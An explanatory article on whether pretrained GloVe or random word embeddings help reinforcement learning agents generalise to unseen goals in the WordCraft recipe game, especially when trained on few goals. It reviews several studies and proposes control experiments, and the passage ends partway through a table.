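# Pretrained and random word embeddings in reinforcement learning with little data

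## What are word embeddings, and how does an agent use them?

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word inside a neural network. Networks do arithmetic, so a program that has to act on words such as "river" or "bread" must first convert each word into numbers. Researchers mostly either compute these vectors from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors, or draw them at random. The choice matters in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error, because an agent trained on a limited set of words will eventually encounter words it wasn't trained on. Vectors computed from text usually help it then, but not always. In *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods* (Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof, 2022), the agent with text-based vectors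 went from among the best to the worst when the share of goals used for training in a word game was cut from 80% to 10%.

### An agent that picks named things

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a reward. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which here is a neural network. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

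In the game *WordCraft*, by Jiang, Luketina and colleagues (2020), the agent must combine two things to make a third. For example, the goal might be "mud", with "water", "earth", "moon" and "butterfly" on the table. The state consists of the goal, the things on the table and whatever the agent has already picked up. An action is picking one thing. The reward is 1 if the agent makes mud and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the agent which pick was right. It tries things, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that picks that led to reward become more likely.

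The network uses the vectors to score the things on the table. In the simplest possible policy, the score of a thing with vector x is the dot product v·x, which is found by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in a list of weights v and adding up the results. The agent picks things with higher scores more often. Suppose picking "water" earns a reward, and the algorithm responds by moving v a small step in the direction of the vector for "water". This raises the score of "water" and changes the score of every other word in proportion to the dot product between its vector and the vector for "water". If "rain" points in nearly the same direction as "water", the agent becomes more likely to pick "rain" even if it has never tried it. If the two vectors are at a right angle, the score of "rain" stays the same.

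Real policy networks have several layers and take the goal into account, so the calculation is more complicated. But their first layer works this way, which is why the geometry of the vectors matters so much. Before the agent has received any reward, the embedding determines which words the agent will generalize between at the start of training.

### How GloVe turns text into vectors

The pretrained embeddings in most of the experiments discussed here come from GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). The method uses only word counts from a body of text, without a dictionary or human labels. For each word i, a program tallies how often each other word j appears within ten words on either side. A word m places away adds 1/m to the tally, so nearer words count for more. The total for the pair is X_ij. With the 400,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary, the table of these totals has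 160 billion cells, most of them zero.

Raw counts of neighbouring words are a poor guide to meaning, since common words appear next to almost everything. Pennington and colleagues looked at ratios instead. In a corpus of six billion words, the share of neighbours that were "solid" was 8.9 times as large for "ice" as for "steam". The ratio was 0.085 for "gas", 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither. So a word helps to distinguish ice from steam only if its ratio is far from 1.

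They wanted these ratios to show up as differences between vectors. Each word gets a vector w_i for its role as the word in the middle and a second vector w̃_k for its role as a neighbour, and a short derivation leads to the requirement

w_i · w̃_k = log P_ik = log X_ik − log X_i

where X_i is the sum of all the counts for word i. The last term depends only on how common word i is, so it can move into a single number per word, a bias b_i. A second bias b̃_k makes the two roles symmetrical. No set of vectors of reasonable length can satisfy this for every pair at once, so GloVe looks for the best compromise, the vectors and biases that minimise

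J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

with the sum running over all pairs of words. The bracket is the error for one pair. The factor f decides how much that error counts. It is zero for pairs that never occur together, grows as (X_ij/100) to the power 3/4, and stays at 1 from a count of 100 upwards. A pair with a count of 1 therefore gets a weight of about 0.03, which keeps chance encounters from swamping the fit, and pairs like "of the" cannot dominate it either. At the end, each word's embedding is the sum of its two vectors, typically 50 to 300 numbers long.

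Why do words that people use alike end up close together? Subtract the requirement for one word from the requirement for another, and what remains is

(w_i − w_j) · w̃_k = log (P_ik / P_jk)

For "ice" minus "steam", the right-hand side is about 2.2 when k is "solid", −2.5 when it is "gas" and almost zero when it is "fashion". If two words have the same neighbours in similar proportions, every ratio is close to 1 and every logarithm is close to 0, so the difference between their vectors must be nearly at a right angle to the vector of every possible neighbour. There are hundreds of thousands of neighbours, and their vectors point in many different directions in a space of 300 dimensions, so this is only possible if the difference is close to zero. The two words therefore have almost the same vector.

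Words that are used alike may be related or similar in meaning, and word vectors do a poor job of separating the two. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared GloVe vectors with human ratings of word pairs. The ranking from the 300-dimensional vectors of 2014 had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ranking on MEN, which contains ratings of how *related* two words are, but only 0.37 on SimLex-999, which contains ratings of how *similar* the two things are. A cup and coffee, for example, are closely related but not similar. The vectors handle opposites even worse. In one set that Carlson and colleagues trained on newer text, the ten pairs on which the vectors differed most from the human ratings were all antonyms that came out too close, such as "agree" and "argue". People use both words about the same kinds of conversation, so many of the same words appear near them.

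A word's embedding therefore encodes both its topic and the kind of thing it refers to. It also encodes some connotation, since words that attract praise and words that attract alarm have different neighbours. It probably encodes frequency too. The bias terms are meant to absorb frequency, but if the neighbour vectors share a common direction, a word's position along that direction has the same effect as a bias, and nothing in the objective prevents this. Pennington and colleagues found that training with narrow windows favours grammatical patterns, while wide windows capture more meaning. An agent receives all this information as one list of numbers, with nothing to indicate which part is relevant to the rewards in its game.

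### Random embeddings

A random embedding is made without using any text. For each word, the programmer draws d numbers from a bell curve to form a vector, then rescales it to length 1 if all vectors should have the same length. This procedure makes every direction equally likely (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*).

Two such vectors are almost always close to a right angle. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The dot product therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.058 for d = 300. At that size, about 95% of pairs have a dot product between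 −0.12 and 0.12, which puts them within seven degrees of a right angle.

In the simple policy above, learning about "water" then changes the score of "rain" by roughly 6% as much as the score of "water", and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The same goes for "moon", since every word looks unrelated to every other.

Random vectors are good at telling words apart. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) points out that one can add up the random vectors of several words and still recover which words went into the sum, by taking its dot product with each candidate's vector. An agent with random embeddings can therefore learn good rules about the words it trains on, but those rules don't carry over to other words. Höpner and colleagues built a toy task in which every state was a random vector and the test used newly drawn ones, and they saw "no possibility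 for generalisation" for the plain agent. Hash encoding extends the use of random vectors by giving one to each whole text instead of each word.

GloVe, by contrast, gives the agent a semantic prior: knowledge of word meaning that it has before it receives any reward.

### Frozen and fine-tuned vectors

Whether the embeddings start out pretrained or random, the researcher has to decide whether training may change them. Frozen embeddings stay fixed while the rest of the network learns. Training also updates fine-tuned embeddings using the reward signal, so the vectors for two words that work the same way in the game can become more similar, even if they started out random.

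Fine-tuning updates only the vectors of words that occur in training. A word that never occurs keeps its initial vector. If that vector was random, it is still random at test time, however long the agent has trained. If it came from GloVe, it is unchanged, but the vectors that were near it may have moved, and the rest of the network has adapted to their new positions.

### What counts as a new task?

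Whether any of this matters depends on how the agent is tested. The easiest test repeats the training tasks. A harder one combines known words in new ways, such as "water" with "earth" when the agent has only met them separately. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this systematicity. The hardest test uses words that the agent never met in training. The last two tests involve out-of-distribution generalisation when their tasks differ systematically from the training tasks, as when a researcher holds back particular words or goals.

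Collell, Van Gool and Moens (2017), in *Acquiring Common Sense Spatial Knowledge through Implicit Spatial Templates*, ran all three tests with the same network. They used ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every example and no rewards. The network receives three words, such as "man riding elephant", and the position and size of the man in a photograph, then predicts the position and size of the elephant. They compared 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, random vectors with the same mean and spread, and one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1 in a place reserved for that word. The scores are R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score of a constant guess.

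| Test examples | GloVe | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 word combinations, also in training | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.791 |
| The same combinations, held back from training | 0.746 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
| 25 words, also in training | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| The same words, held back from training | 0.633 | 0.438 | 0.425 |

GloVe's information about word meaning gave almost no benefit on familiar words. Random vectors did about as well, even on combinations that the network had never seen, and one-hot vectors did slightly better than both. GloVe did much better only when the words themselves were new. Random vectors still scored well above zero on new words, presumably because the other words and the box around the first object provide a lot of information. Collell and colleagues kept the embeddings frozen and report that this choice had little effect. They also had hundreds of thousands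 of examples covering thousands of different words, so their result doesn't show what happens when training covers only a few words.

The main test in the later experiments, the unseen-goal test, falls between testing new combinations and testing new words. The agent has to make something that was never a goal in training, but whose name may well have appeared as an ingredient. For example, the agent may know "mud" as an ingredient and now has to work out how to make it.

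### Overfitting, and what "little data" means

An agent overfits when its policy relies on features of the training tasks that do not carry over to others. One measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, the average reward on training tasks minus the average reward on test tasks. Kirk and colleagues warn against using it alone, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of zero.

Overfitting often comes from a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and reward that holds in the training tasks but not in the test tasks. For example, an agent might train on ten goals whose right ingredients all happen to be kitchen words. A policy that picks the ingredient closest to "kitchen" will then earn full reward in training. The embedding correctly places these words close together, but their link to reward is an accident of the ten goals, so the policy may fail on a new goal that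 needs something else, such as a volcano.

More practice on the same ten goals will not expose the accident, so the amount of data in reinforcement learning depends on whether we count steps or distinct situations. Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, has a standard protocol of 25 million training steps on 200 fixed levels, or 125,000 steps per level on average. That is a lot of experience, but it gives the agent only 200 distinct situations from which to learn what levels have in common.

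Here, a low-data setting is one with few distinct goals, words or games, however many steps the agent plays with them. Höpner and colleagues use the phrase in this sense to describe training on a tenth of the goals. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) note that policies tend to overfit to the conditions they were trained in, and that generalising from only a few such conditions is impossible without enough structure or prior information. Pretrained embeddings might supply that information if the word similarities they capture from text are the ones that matter in the game.

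## When do pretrained embeddings help an agent handle new words?

Jiang and colleagues made WordCraft to test whether an agent can use knowledge about words that it did not get from rewards. Knowing that birds fly and that steel is a metal helps an agent in WordCraft. Chess is a poor test of this because knowing about real bishops doesn't help anyone play it.

### A game made of recipes

The recipes come from Little Alchemy 2, an online game whose players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine things two at a time to discover new ones. Jiang and colleagues took over its 700 things and 3,417 recipes, so a thing has about five recipes on average. Some of them are:

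| Goal | Recipes |
|---|---|
| airplane | bird + metal, bird + steel |
| telescope | glass + sky, glass + star, glass + space |
| pasta | flour + egg |
| batter | flour + milk |
| alcohol | fruit + time, juice + time |
| sand castle | sand + castle |
| hay bale | hay + hay |

Little Alchemy 2 is one long, open-ended game, and WordCraft splits it into many short tasks. For each task, a program draws a goal, the ingredients of one of its recipes and some distractors, which are items the agent doesn't need. If the two items the agent picks form a recipe, the product appears on the table. The episode ends when the agent makes the goal or runs out of attempts. Researchers can make the tasks harder by adding distractors or by choosing goals that need an intermediate product, such as "kite", which requires making "paper" first.

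By default, the agent gets one attempt at a task that needs a single combination. It can pick the same item twice, since hay combined with hay makes a hay bale. With one distractor, the agent usually has three items to choose from. Two of the nine possible ordered pairs are correct, so random guessing succeeds about 22% of the time. With eight distractors, it succeeds about 2% of the time.

### How the agent scores the things on the table

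The number of things on the table varies, and their order shouldn't matter. The policy network therefore uses attention, a method that compares one vector, the query, with a vector for each available item, the key. The query depends on the goal and on what the agent has already picked. The score of thing i is

α_i = Q([x_g; x_s1; x_s2]) · K(x_i) / √d_k

where x_g is the embedding of the goal, x_s1 and x_s2 are the embeddings of the things picked so far (a placeholder fills an empty slot), and x_i is the embedding of thing i. The semicolons mean that the three vectors stand end to end. Training adjusts the weights inside Q and K, each of which produces a vector of d_k = 300 numbers, and dividing by √d_k keeps the scores at a moderate size. The network then converts the scores into probabilities:

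π(i) = exp(α_i) / Σ_j exp(α_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three things, for example, give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

A simplified version of this formula shows how a lesson about one goal carries over to another. Leave out the scaling and the earlier picks, and merge the two maps into a single matrix M, so that the score is x_g · M x_i. Suppose the agent earns a reward for picking "bird" when the goal is "airplane", and the training algorithm changes M a little to raise that score. The score of some other thing i′ for some other goal g′ then changes in proportion to

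(x_airplane · x_g′) (x_bird · x_i′)

What the agent learns about one goal and one thing applies to another pair to the extent that the two goals have similar vectors and so do the two things. If all vectors have length 1 and the dot product of "airplane" and "helicopter" is 0.7, the score of "bird" for making a helicopter rises by 70% as much as its score for making an airplane. With random embeddings, the dot product is close to zero, so the agent learns almost nothing about helicopters.

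The same network can also learn to pick the ingredients closest in meaning to the goal, a rule that applies to every goal. It follows this rule when M is the identity matrix, which leaves x_i unchanged and makes the score x_g · x_i. With GloVe, the rule should find "sand" and "castle" for "sand castle" without training on that goal. The rule is useless with random embeddings, because every ingredient's vector is nearly at a right angle to the goal's.

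### The test on unseen recipes

Jiang and colleagues trained the agent for three million steps on 80% of the recipes, about 2,730 of them, and tested it on the rest. A single-combination task takes two picks, so the agent played about 1.5 million tasks, or roughly 550 for each training recipe. It had plenty of practice with those recipes, and the test measured how well it could handle combinations it had never practised.

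Agents with GloVe embeddings did much better on the unseen recipes. They kept their lead when the number of distractors rose from one to eight, although the success rate fell. Jiang and colleagues report the results as learning curves and don't name the embeddings that GloVe outperformed in their discussion. Their code has settings for one-hot and random vectors, so they probably compared GloVe with one or both.

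The code can also shuffle the GloVe vectors among the words, so that "bird" might get the vector for "leather". This is a useful control because GloVe vectors differ from random ones in more than meaning. For example, they have different lengths and may share common directions. Shuffling keeps these properties and changes only which word gets which vector. If an agent does better with the true vectors than with the shuffled ones, it must be using information about the particular words.

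A new recipe can also have a goal the agent has already seen. The agent may have learned to make an airplane from "bird" and "metal", and then be given "bird" and "steel" in the test. It only has to treat steel like metal, a kind of similarity that GloVe captures well.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had two people play the game, one at each difficulty setting. Neither knew the game beforehand. Each practised on 40 tasks and then played 40 test tasks, and the eight distractors made little difference to their scores. This is too little data to measure human performance precisely. If a player's true success rate were 80%, their score on 40 tasks would fall within 12 percentage points of that rate 95% of the time, and some players may be much better than others.

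The agents still had a lot to learn about the recipes. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate program on the links between ingredients and products, and added its predictions to the agent's scores. When the program had learned from all the recipes, including those in the test, the agent's success rate on the test rose dramatically. When it had learned only from the training recipes, the agent improved faster at first but ended up about as good as an agent without the program. Using the training recipes this way therefore gave no lasting benefit. To do better, an agent needs information from another source, such as a text corpus.

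### Do the results hold for unseen goals?

Höpner and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same training algorithm and a similar attention network, and specified that the alternative to GloVe was random embeddings. They also ran the unseen-goal test, using 80% of the possible goals for training.

They trained each kind of agent in three versions. One used only word embeddings, and the other two added different forms of class abstraction, with classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. On unseen goals, the agents with random embeddings and no classes did worst. Adding classes to random embeddings improved the results, but switching to GloVe improved them more. Adding classes to GloVe made the agent learn faster but didn't improve its final performance on new goals. The results on unseen recipes followed a similar pattern.

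Höpner and colleagues provide stronger evidence than the original experiment because they name the baseline and average their results over several training runs, each with different random numbers (ten runs for unseen goals and five for unseen recipes). They present these results as curves, and even the best agents failed often on unseen goals, with average test rewards below roughly 0.7.

The comparison is slightly less clean because the plain agent's learning rate, which sets how far the network's weights move at each update, was not the same throughout. It was 0.001, except with GloVe on unseen goals, where the agent "had to be trained" at 0.0001. Höpner and colleagues searched over learning rates for their agents, so it makes sense that the settings differ. But the change suggests that the GloVe agent's success on new goals was sensitive to how it was trained.

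### Why did word vectors work better than classes?

Höpner and colleagues attribute the result to the game's recipes, which rarely follow rules about classes and often combine things that are related in meaning. For example, glass combines with sky, star or space to make a telescope. A database of classes may put those three far apart because they are different kinds of thing, but people write about them in the same contexts, so their GloVe vectors should be close. An agent that has learned the recipe with "star" therefore has a good chance of finding the one with "space".

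Classes can also be too coarse. Flour and egg make pasta, while flour and milk make batter. If an agent sees both egg and milk only as "food", it can't tell which to pick for pasta. GloVe places the two words fairly close together, but their vectors still differ, and a network can learn to use the difference.

Classes probably added little to GloVe because its vectors already contain much of the same information. Words for birds, for example, appear in similar contexts, so the vectors help show which things are birds. Giving the agent the class explicitly would still save it the time needed to find this information, which may explain the faster learning.

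This explanation comes from inspecting the recipes after the experiment. Höpner and colleagues did not measure how often similarity in text predicts a recipe. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, using supervised learning on Little Alchemy 2 itself. They gave two neural networks the pretrained word vectors for a pair of things. One network predicted whether the two things would combine, which only 3,452 of 259,560 possible pairs do, and the other predicted the product. Using only predictions for pairs the networks had not trained on, they estimated how many further things each product would help to make. These estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values.

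The vectors may be less powerful than that number suggests. The calculation multiplied the predicted probabilities by the true values for each possible product, so some of the correlation was built in. There was also no comparison with random vectors. The result does suggest that the game has enough regularity for a network to learn from when it is trained on most of the pairs.

Brändle and colleagues also ran an experiment on people that resembles the choice between GloVe and random embeddings. They made two versions of the older game Little Alchemy 1 with identical recipes. In one, 97 people combined items with ordinary names. In the other, 98 people saw scrambled pictures and names such as "Vode" and "Froint". The first group discovered 89 items on average and the second only 28, but the first group also made more attempts (466 on average against 159), so much of the gap may come from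 persistence. The players' choices are better evidence that meaning guided them. Players who saw ordinary names tended to try a new item immediately if it could lead to many others, and this tendency disappeared with meaningless names.

Meaning doesn't determine every recipe, because one person designed the game. Someone who knows what alcohol is might still not think to make it by combining fruit with "time". Modern language models capture far more about words than GloVe does, but they can also get recipes wrong. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) reported that a language-model agent succeeded on 55% of WordCraft test tasks, and on 64% once it could look up examples of its own past successes. Experience with the game's recipes can therefore help an agent even when its model already captures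 what the words mean. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the agent used an older model and the tasks may have differed in difficulty from those above.

### Using an old skill to reach a new goal

Word vectors can also help an agent decide which of its existing skills to try. Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré tested this in *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a simulated apartment with ten objects: a shower, bathtub and toilet in the bathroom; a stove, toaster, table and microwave in the kitchen; and a bed, wardrobe and nightstand in the bedroom. The agent started in the corridor, saw only camera images, and had 500 steps to reach an object whose name it received as a vector of 300 numbers. The objects were plain cubes and spheres in arbitrary colours, so the agent could not tell from a bathtub's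 appearance that it belonged in a bathroom.

Pretrained word vectors and one-hot vectors led to similar results on four goals that the agent practised. This agrees with what Collell and colleagues found for familiar words in photographs. Another experiment began with an agent that could already reach the shower, toilet, bed and toaster. A new policy, starting from random weights, then had to learn to reach the bathtub.

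Reinforcement learning agents often explore by taking a random action with some probability ε, and otherwise taking the action they currently rate highest. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues replaced a fifth of the random actions with the action that the old policy would take towards a goal it had mastered. At each step, the new policy therefore had these options:

- with probability 1 − ε, take the action it rated highest for reaching the bathtub
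- with probability 0.2ε, take the action the old policy would choose for the mastered goal
- with probability 0.8ε, take a random action

The method chooses the mastered goal by comparing the word vector for "bathtub" with those of the four known goals, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1. "Shower" was the most similar, followed by "toilet". Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues then tried all four goals and found that "shower" helped most, with "toilet" performing similarly. Using "bed" or "toaster" made learning slower than using no old skill, because the old policy kept leading the agent to the wrong room.

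The embedding helped here because texts that mention bathtubs also tend to mention showers, and because the two objects were in the same room. In an apartment with the bathtub in the bedroom, the same word vectors would probably have sent the agent to the wrong place. The losses with "bed" and "toaster" suggest how much such a mistake can hurt performance. The evidence is thin, though, because there was only one apartment layout and one new goal, and each curve was an average over three runs. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues call the results preliminary.

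### A higher score without a test on new words

An agent may score higher with pretrained embeddings for reasons that have little to do with understanding new words. Vassoyan, Vie and Lemberger (2023), in *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that recommends texts to students. They cut six online courses on data science and programming into short documents, which the agent recommended one after another to simulated students. The agent earned one point each time a student found a document to be at the right level, which happened only if the document came at its original place in the course. A perfect agent would therefore earn as many points as there were documents, while a random one would average one point.

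The agent's network linked each document to its keywords and represented each keyword as a vector. Vassoyan and colleagues compared one-hot vectors with pretrained vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which uses Wikipedia to compute vectors for words and article subjects. They trained the agent on each course for 50 episodes and averaged the final scores over 25 runs.

| Course | Documents | Wikipedia2Vec | One-hot |
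|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 16.48 ± 2.66 | 13.36 ± 1.74 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.84 ± 0.14 | 10.28 ± 0.37 |
| 3 | 19 | 14.40 ± 1.31 | 11.68 ± 1.13 |
| 4 | 28 | 15.16 ± 0.90 | 12.52 ± 0.98 |
| 5 | 18 | 9.80 ± 2.13 | 7.56 ± 1.83 |
| 6 | 20 | 11.24 ± 1.52 | 8.24 ± 0.84 |

Wikipedia2Vec had the higher average on all six courses, by between 5% and 36%, although the error margins overlap on courses 1 and 5. Vassoyan and colleagues still doubted that their agent had used the keywords' meanings. The margins were wide and the two versions of the agent had similar learning curves, so they thought it more likely that the agent had "overfit" to each course.

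The experiment can't show whether pretrained embeddings help with new words, because the agent was trained and scored on the same documents. It never encountered a new keyword, and memorizing the order of the course was enough to do well. The two sets of vectors also differ in more than meaning. One-hot vectors are almost entirely zeros, while every number in a Wikipedia2Vec vector can carry information, and this difference alone may change how quickly a network learns. Random vectors of the same length as the Wikipedia2Vec vectors would have been a better comparison. Training the agent on some courses and testing it on another would show whether it used meaning.

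### Similar in text and similar in use

Pretrained embeddings help with a new word or goal when the words near it in text also have a similar role in the task. This explains the successes in both WordCraft, where metal and steel each combine with a bird to make an airplane, and the apartment, where showers and bathtubs are both in the bathroom. What an agent learns about one word in each pair is then also true of the other.

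Accurate vectors don't guarantee that an agent will handle new words correctly. GloVe accurately places egg and milk near each other, since people buy them together and bake with both. But after an agent learns to make pasta from flour and egg, it also becomes more likely to pick milk for pasta, which is wrong. In the simplified formula above, milk's score rises in proportion to its similarity to egg, whether or not the recipe uses milk.

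Some games deliberately give objects names that don't indicate how they can be used. *Connect the Dots* (2026) contains an alchemy game for language-model agents in which the element names have no connection to the real world, and the instructions tell the agent not to guess recipes from them. Even accurate knowledge of word meanings doesn't help in this game.

In most tasks the match is partial, but an agent can still do well if it learns which similarities to use. The matrix M can give some directions in the embedding space a large weight and others almost none, so a network can learn to separate egg from milk while still treating steel like metal. It can learn this only from goals where the difference affects the reward. With 80% of the things in WordCraft available as training goals, the agent had roughly 560 goals to learn from.

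## What happened when the agent was trained on a tenth of the goals?

Höpner and colleagues also trained WordCraft agents on 10% of the goals instead of the usual 80%, which cut the number of training goals from about 560 to about 70. All their methods did worse on unseen goals. The agent with GloVe embeddings and no classes had been among the best, but its performance fell the most and it came last.

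Höpner and colleagues wanted to find out whether word vectors are easier to overfit than classes. GloVe had done better than classes at 80%, and they thought this was because word vectors make finer distinctions. But they suggested that when there are few goals, word vectors may contain "spurious correlations which a policy can leverage" to earn rewards in training, and which don't help with new goals. They thought knowledge of classes might be less prone to overfitting, because a class such as "vertebrate" leaves out most of the detail about a particular animal.

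The agents trained on 10% of the goals probably got no less practice than those trained on 80%, which trained for about 1.4 million steps. If the 10% agents trained for as long, and each task took two picks, they played about 700,000 tasks, or 10,000 per goal, compared with 1,250 per goal for the 80% agents.

### The reversal

Höpner and colleagues describe the result in words and show it as curves averaged over five training runs, without a table of scores. Their description covers only some of the agents from the 80% test:

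| Agent | Unseen goals, trained on 80% | Unseen goals, trained on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, no classes | Among the best | Fell most, came last |
| GloVe with classes | About as good as GloVe alone | Not mentioned |
| Random with classes | Worse than GloVe, better than random alone | Fell much less, finished above GloVe |
| Random, no classes | Worst | Not mentioned |

The size of the drop in GloVe's success rate is, on its own, weak evidence that GloVe is more prone to overfitting, because the best agent has the most room to drop. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of new goals and another on 50%, while random guessing succeeds on 22%. If training on fewer goals reduced both to guessing, the better agent would lose 38 percentage points and the other 28, even if both were equally prone to overfitting. The change in ranking is stronger evidence, because if both agents were just falling towards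 guessing, their success rates would converge, but the better agent wouldn't end up behind.

It is unclear how close the GloVe agent came to guessing, because the success rate of guessing depends heavily on the number of distractors, which Höpner and colleagues don't give in their description of the experiment. A score well below the rate for guessing would suggest that the agent tended to choose the wrong ingredients or had learned some other counterproductive behaviour, such as choosing the same thing twice.

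### Both agents knew something about words

The agents with random embeddings that overtook GloVe also had class abstraction, so the result does not show that an agent with little data is better off with random embeddings alone. In Höpner and colleagues' example, class abstraction turns both "goat" and "sheep" into "ungulate", then "mammal", then "vertebrate", then "animal". What the agent learns about ungulates applies to both goats and sheep, even if the two words have unrelated random vectors. Class abstraction therefore gives the agent a semantic prior, as GloVe does, but this prior comes from WordNet, which people compiled by hand, rather than from word counts.

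The experiment compares two sources of knowledge about words, and the one based on classes held up better than GloVe when the agent was trained on a tenth of the goals. Whether GloVe helped or hurt depends on how random embeddings without classes scored at 10%. If GloVe scored higher than they did, it was useful, though less so than classes, and if it scored lower, it was harmful.

Höpner and colleagues write that the GloVe agent "now performs the worst". If they included the plain random agent in this comparison, as they did at 80%, then GloVe hurt performance. However, the only agents they name in the comparison with GloVe are the ones with random embeddings and classes, so it is safer to conclude only that GloVe did worse than those agents.

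It is hard to guess whether the plain random agent would have finished above or below GloVe. On an unseen goal, it gets a vector unrelated to any goal it has practised, so it has to rely on general habits, such as preferring ingredients that appear in many recipes. But it was already the worst agent at 80%, so its performance had less room to fall.

The class agents also have a separate network for each level of abstraction and add up the networks' scores, while the GloVe agent has a single network. The extra networks may affect how easily an agent overfits, regardless of what the classes contain. Giving the class agents a scrambled class tree, in which "goat" might count as a building, would show how much of their advantage comes from correct information about classes.

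### A tenth of what?

Höpner and colleagues describe the training set as 10% of all possible goals in their text, but as 10% of all available recipes in the graph's caption. Both could refer to the same set. Things in Jiang and colleagues' game have about five recipes each on average, so 70 goals with all their recipes make up about a tenth of all recipes.

But a random tenth of the recipes would cover many more goals. If every goal had five recipes, the chance of missing all five for a given goal would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The agent would then train on about 41% of the goals, or roughly 290 instead of 70, though with fewer recipes for each. The number of goals would be somewhat lower in practice, because some goals have more recipes than others.

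The text is probably the better guide, because the agent is tested on unseen goals and the natural way to set up that test is to split the goals between training and testing. If so, the result is about training on few goals, and it doesn't show how an agent would do after training on many goals with only one recipe for each.

Höpner and colleagues also don't specify which goals they used for testing. Training on 80% of the goals left about 140 over, while training on 10% would leave about 630. Testing on all 630 would make the second test more precise, but part of the drop in each agent's performance could come from the change in test goals. This wouldn't affect how the agents ranked at 10%, provided they were all tested on the same goals.

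### Did the GloVe agent overfit?

Höpner and colleagues report only the agents' test results for this experiment. If the GloVe agent also did badly on its 70 training goals, then it failed to learn, and spurious correlations would be the wrong explanation.

A failure to learn is a real possibility, since the GloVe agent had already needed a special learning rate on unseen goals at 80%. The rates were as follows:

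| Agent | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Random or GloVe, no classes | 0.001 |
| GloVe, no classes, unseen goals | 0.0001 |
| With classes, all tests | 0.0001 |

The 10% experiment also tested the agents on unseen goals. If Höpner and colleagues kept the same settings, the GloVe agent and the class agents all trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, so the learning rate can't explain why GloVe fell behind. Under those settings, the agent with plain random embeddings trained at ten times that rate, which would complicate comparing it with GloVe.

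Even so, the same learning rate may suit one agent better than another. Höpner and colleagues don't describe a new search over learning rates for the 10% experiment. The best settings for 560 goals may be poor for 70, where an agent that trains too long has more opportunity to memorise. The GloVe agent might have done much better if training had stopped earlier.

Luck is another possible explanation. If the GloVe agent and the two versions of the class agent were equally good, GloVe would still come last a third of the time. Five runs per agent can be enough to rule out luck, because if two agents were equally good, all five runs of one given agent would finish below all five of the other only once in 252 times. Höpner and colleagues call the difference between the falls substantial, which suggests it was more than noise, but they don't report a statistical test.

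The choice of the 70 goals could matter more than the random numbers used in training. By chance, one set of 70 might contain many foods and another many tools, which would lead the agent to make different mistakes. Höpner and colleagues don't specify whether each run had its own set of goals. If all five runs shared one set, they only show how GloVe does on that set, and a different set might have produced a smaller reversal or none.

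The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to find the spurious correlation. Höpner and colleagues examined how an agent with random embeddings and classes made its choices. For recipes that follow a rule about classes, they plotted the probability of each pick at each level of abstraction. One of these recipes makes an airplane from a bird and something close to a machine. At the ninth level, where the bird appears as a vertebrate, the agent had learned to combine a vertebrate with a machine, which shows that it could use its classes. There is no matching analysis of the GloVe agent, so nobody knows which features of the vectors it relied on or whether they misled it.

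The reversal is therefore some evidence for the hypothesis, which predicted that having fewer goals would hurt GloVe more than classes. Poor settings or an unlucky choice of goals could also have caused it, and this experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Later work by Höpner

The reversal has never been prominent in Höpner's work. The 2022 conference paper includes the graph for 80%, but the 10% experiment is in an online appendix. Its conclusion is about the benefits of classes.

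Höpner's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Algorithms for knowledge-guided sequential decision-making* (2026), returns to the work on classes. According to its abstract, using class hierarchies substantially improves generalisation to unseen objects. The abstract doesn't mention GloVe or training on a tenth of the goals, so it neither supports nor revises the earlier result. Höpner's two first-author papers from 2025 are about other problems, one about dividing recordings of an agent's behaviour into separate tasks and the other about policies that work for different kinds of agents.

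### Experiments that could settle the question

Repeating the experiment should be fairly easy. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, and they created WordCraft partly because researchers lacked lightweight environments for this kind of question.

The most useful addition would be a set of agents that have no classes and differ only in their vectors:

| Vectors | True word meanings | GloVe's arrangement of vectors | GloVe's average length and spread |
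|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GloVe, shuffled among the words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random, matched to GloVe | No | No | Yes |
| Random, standard | No | No | No |

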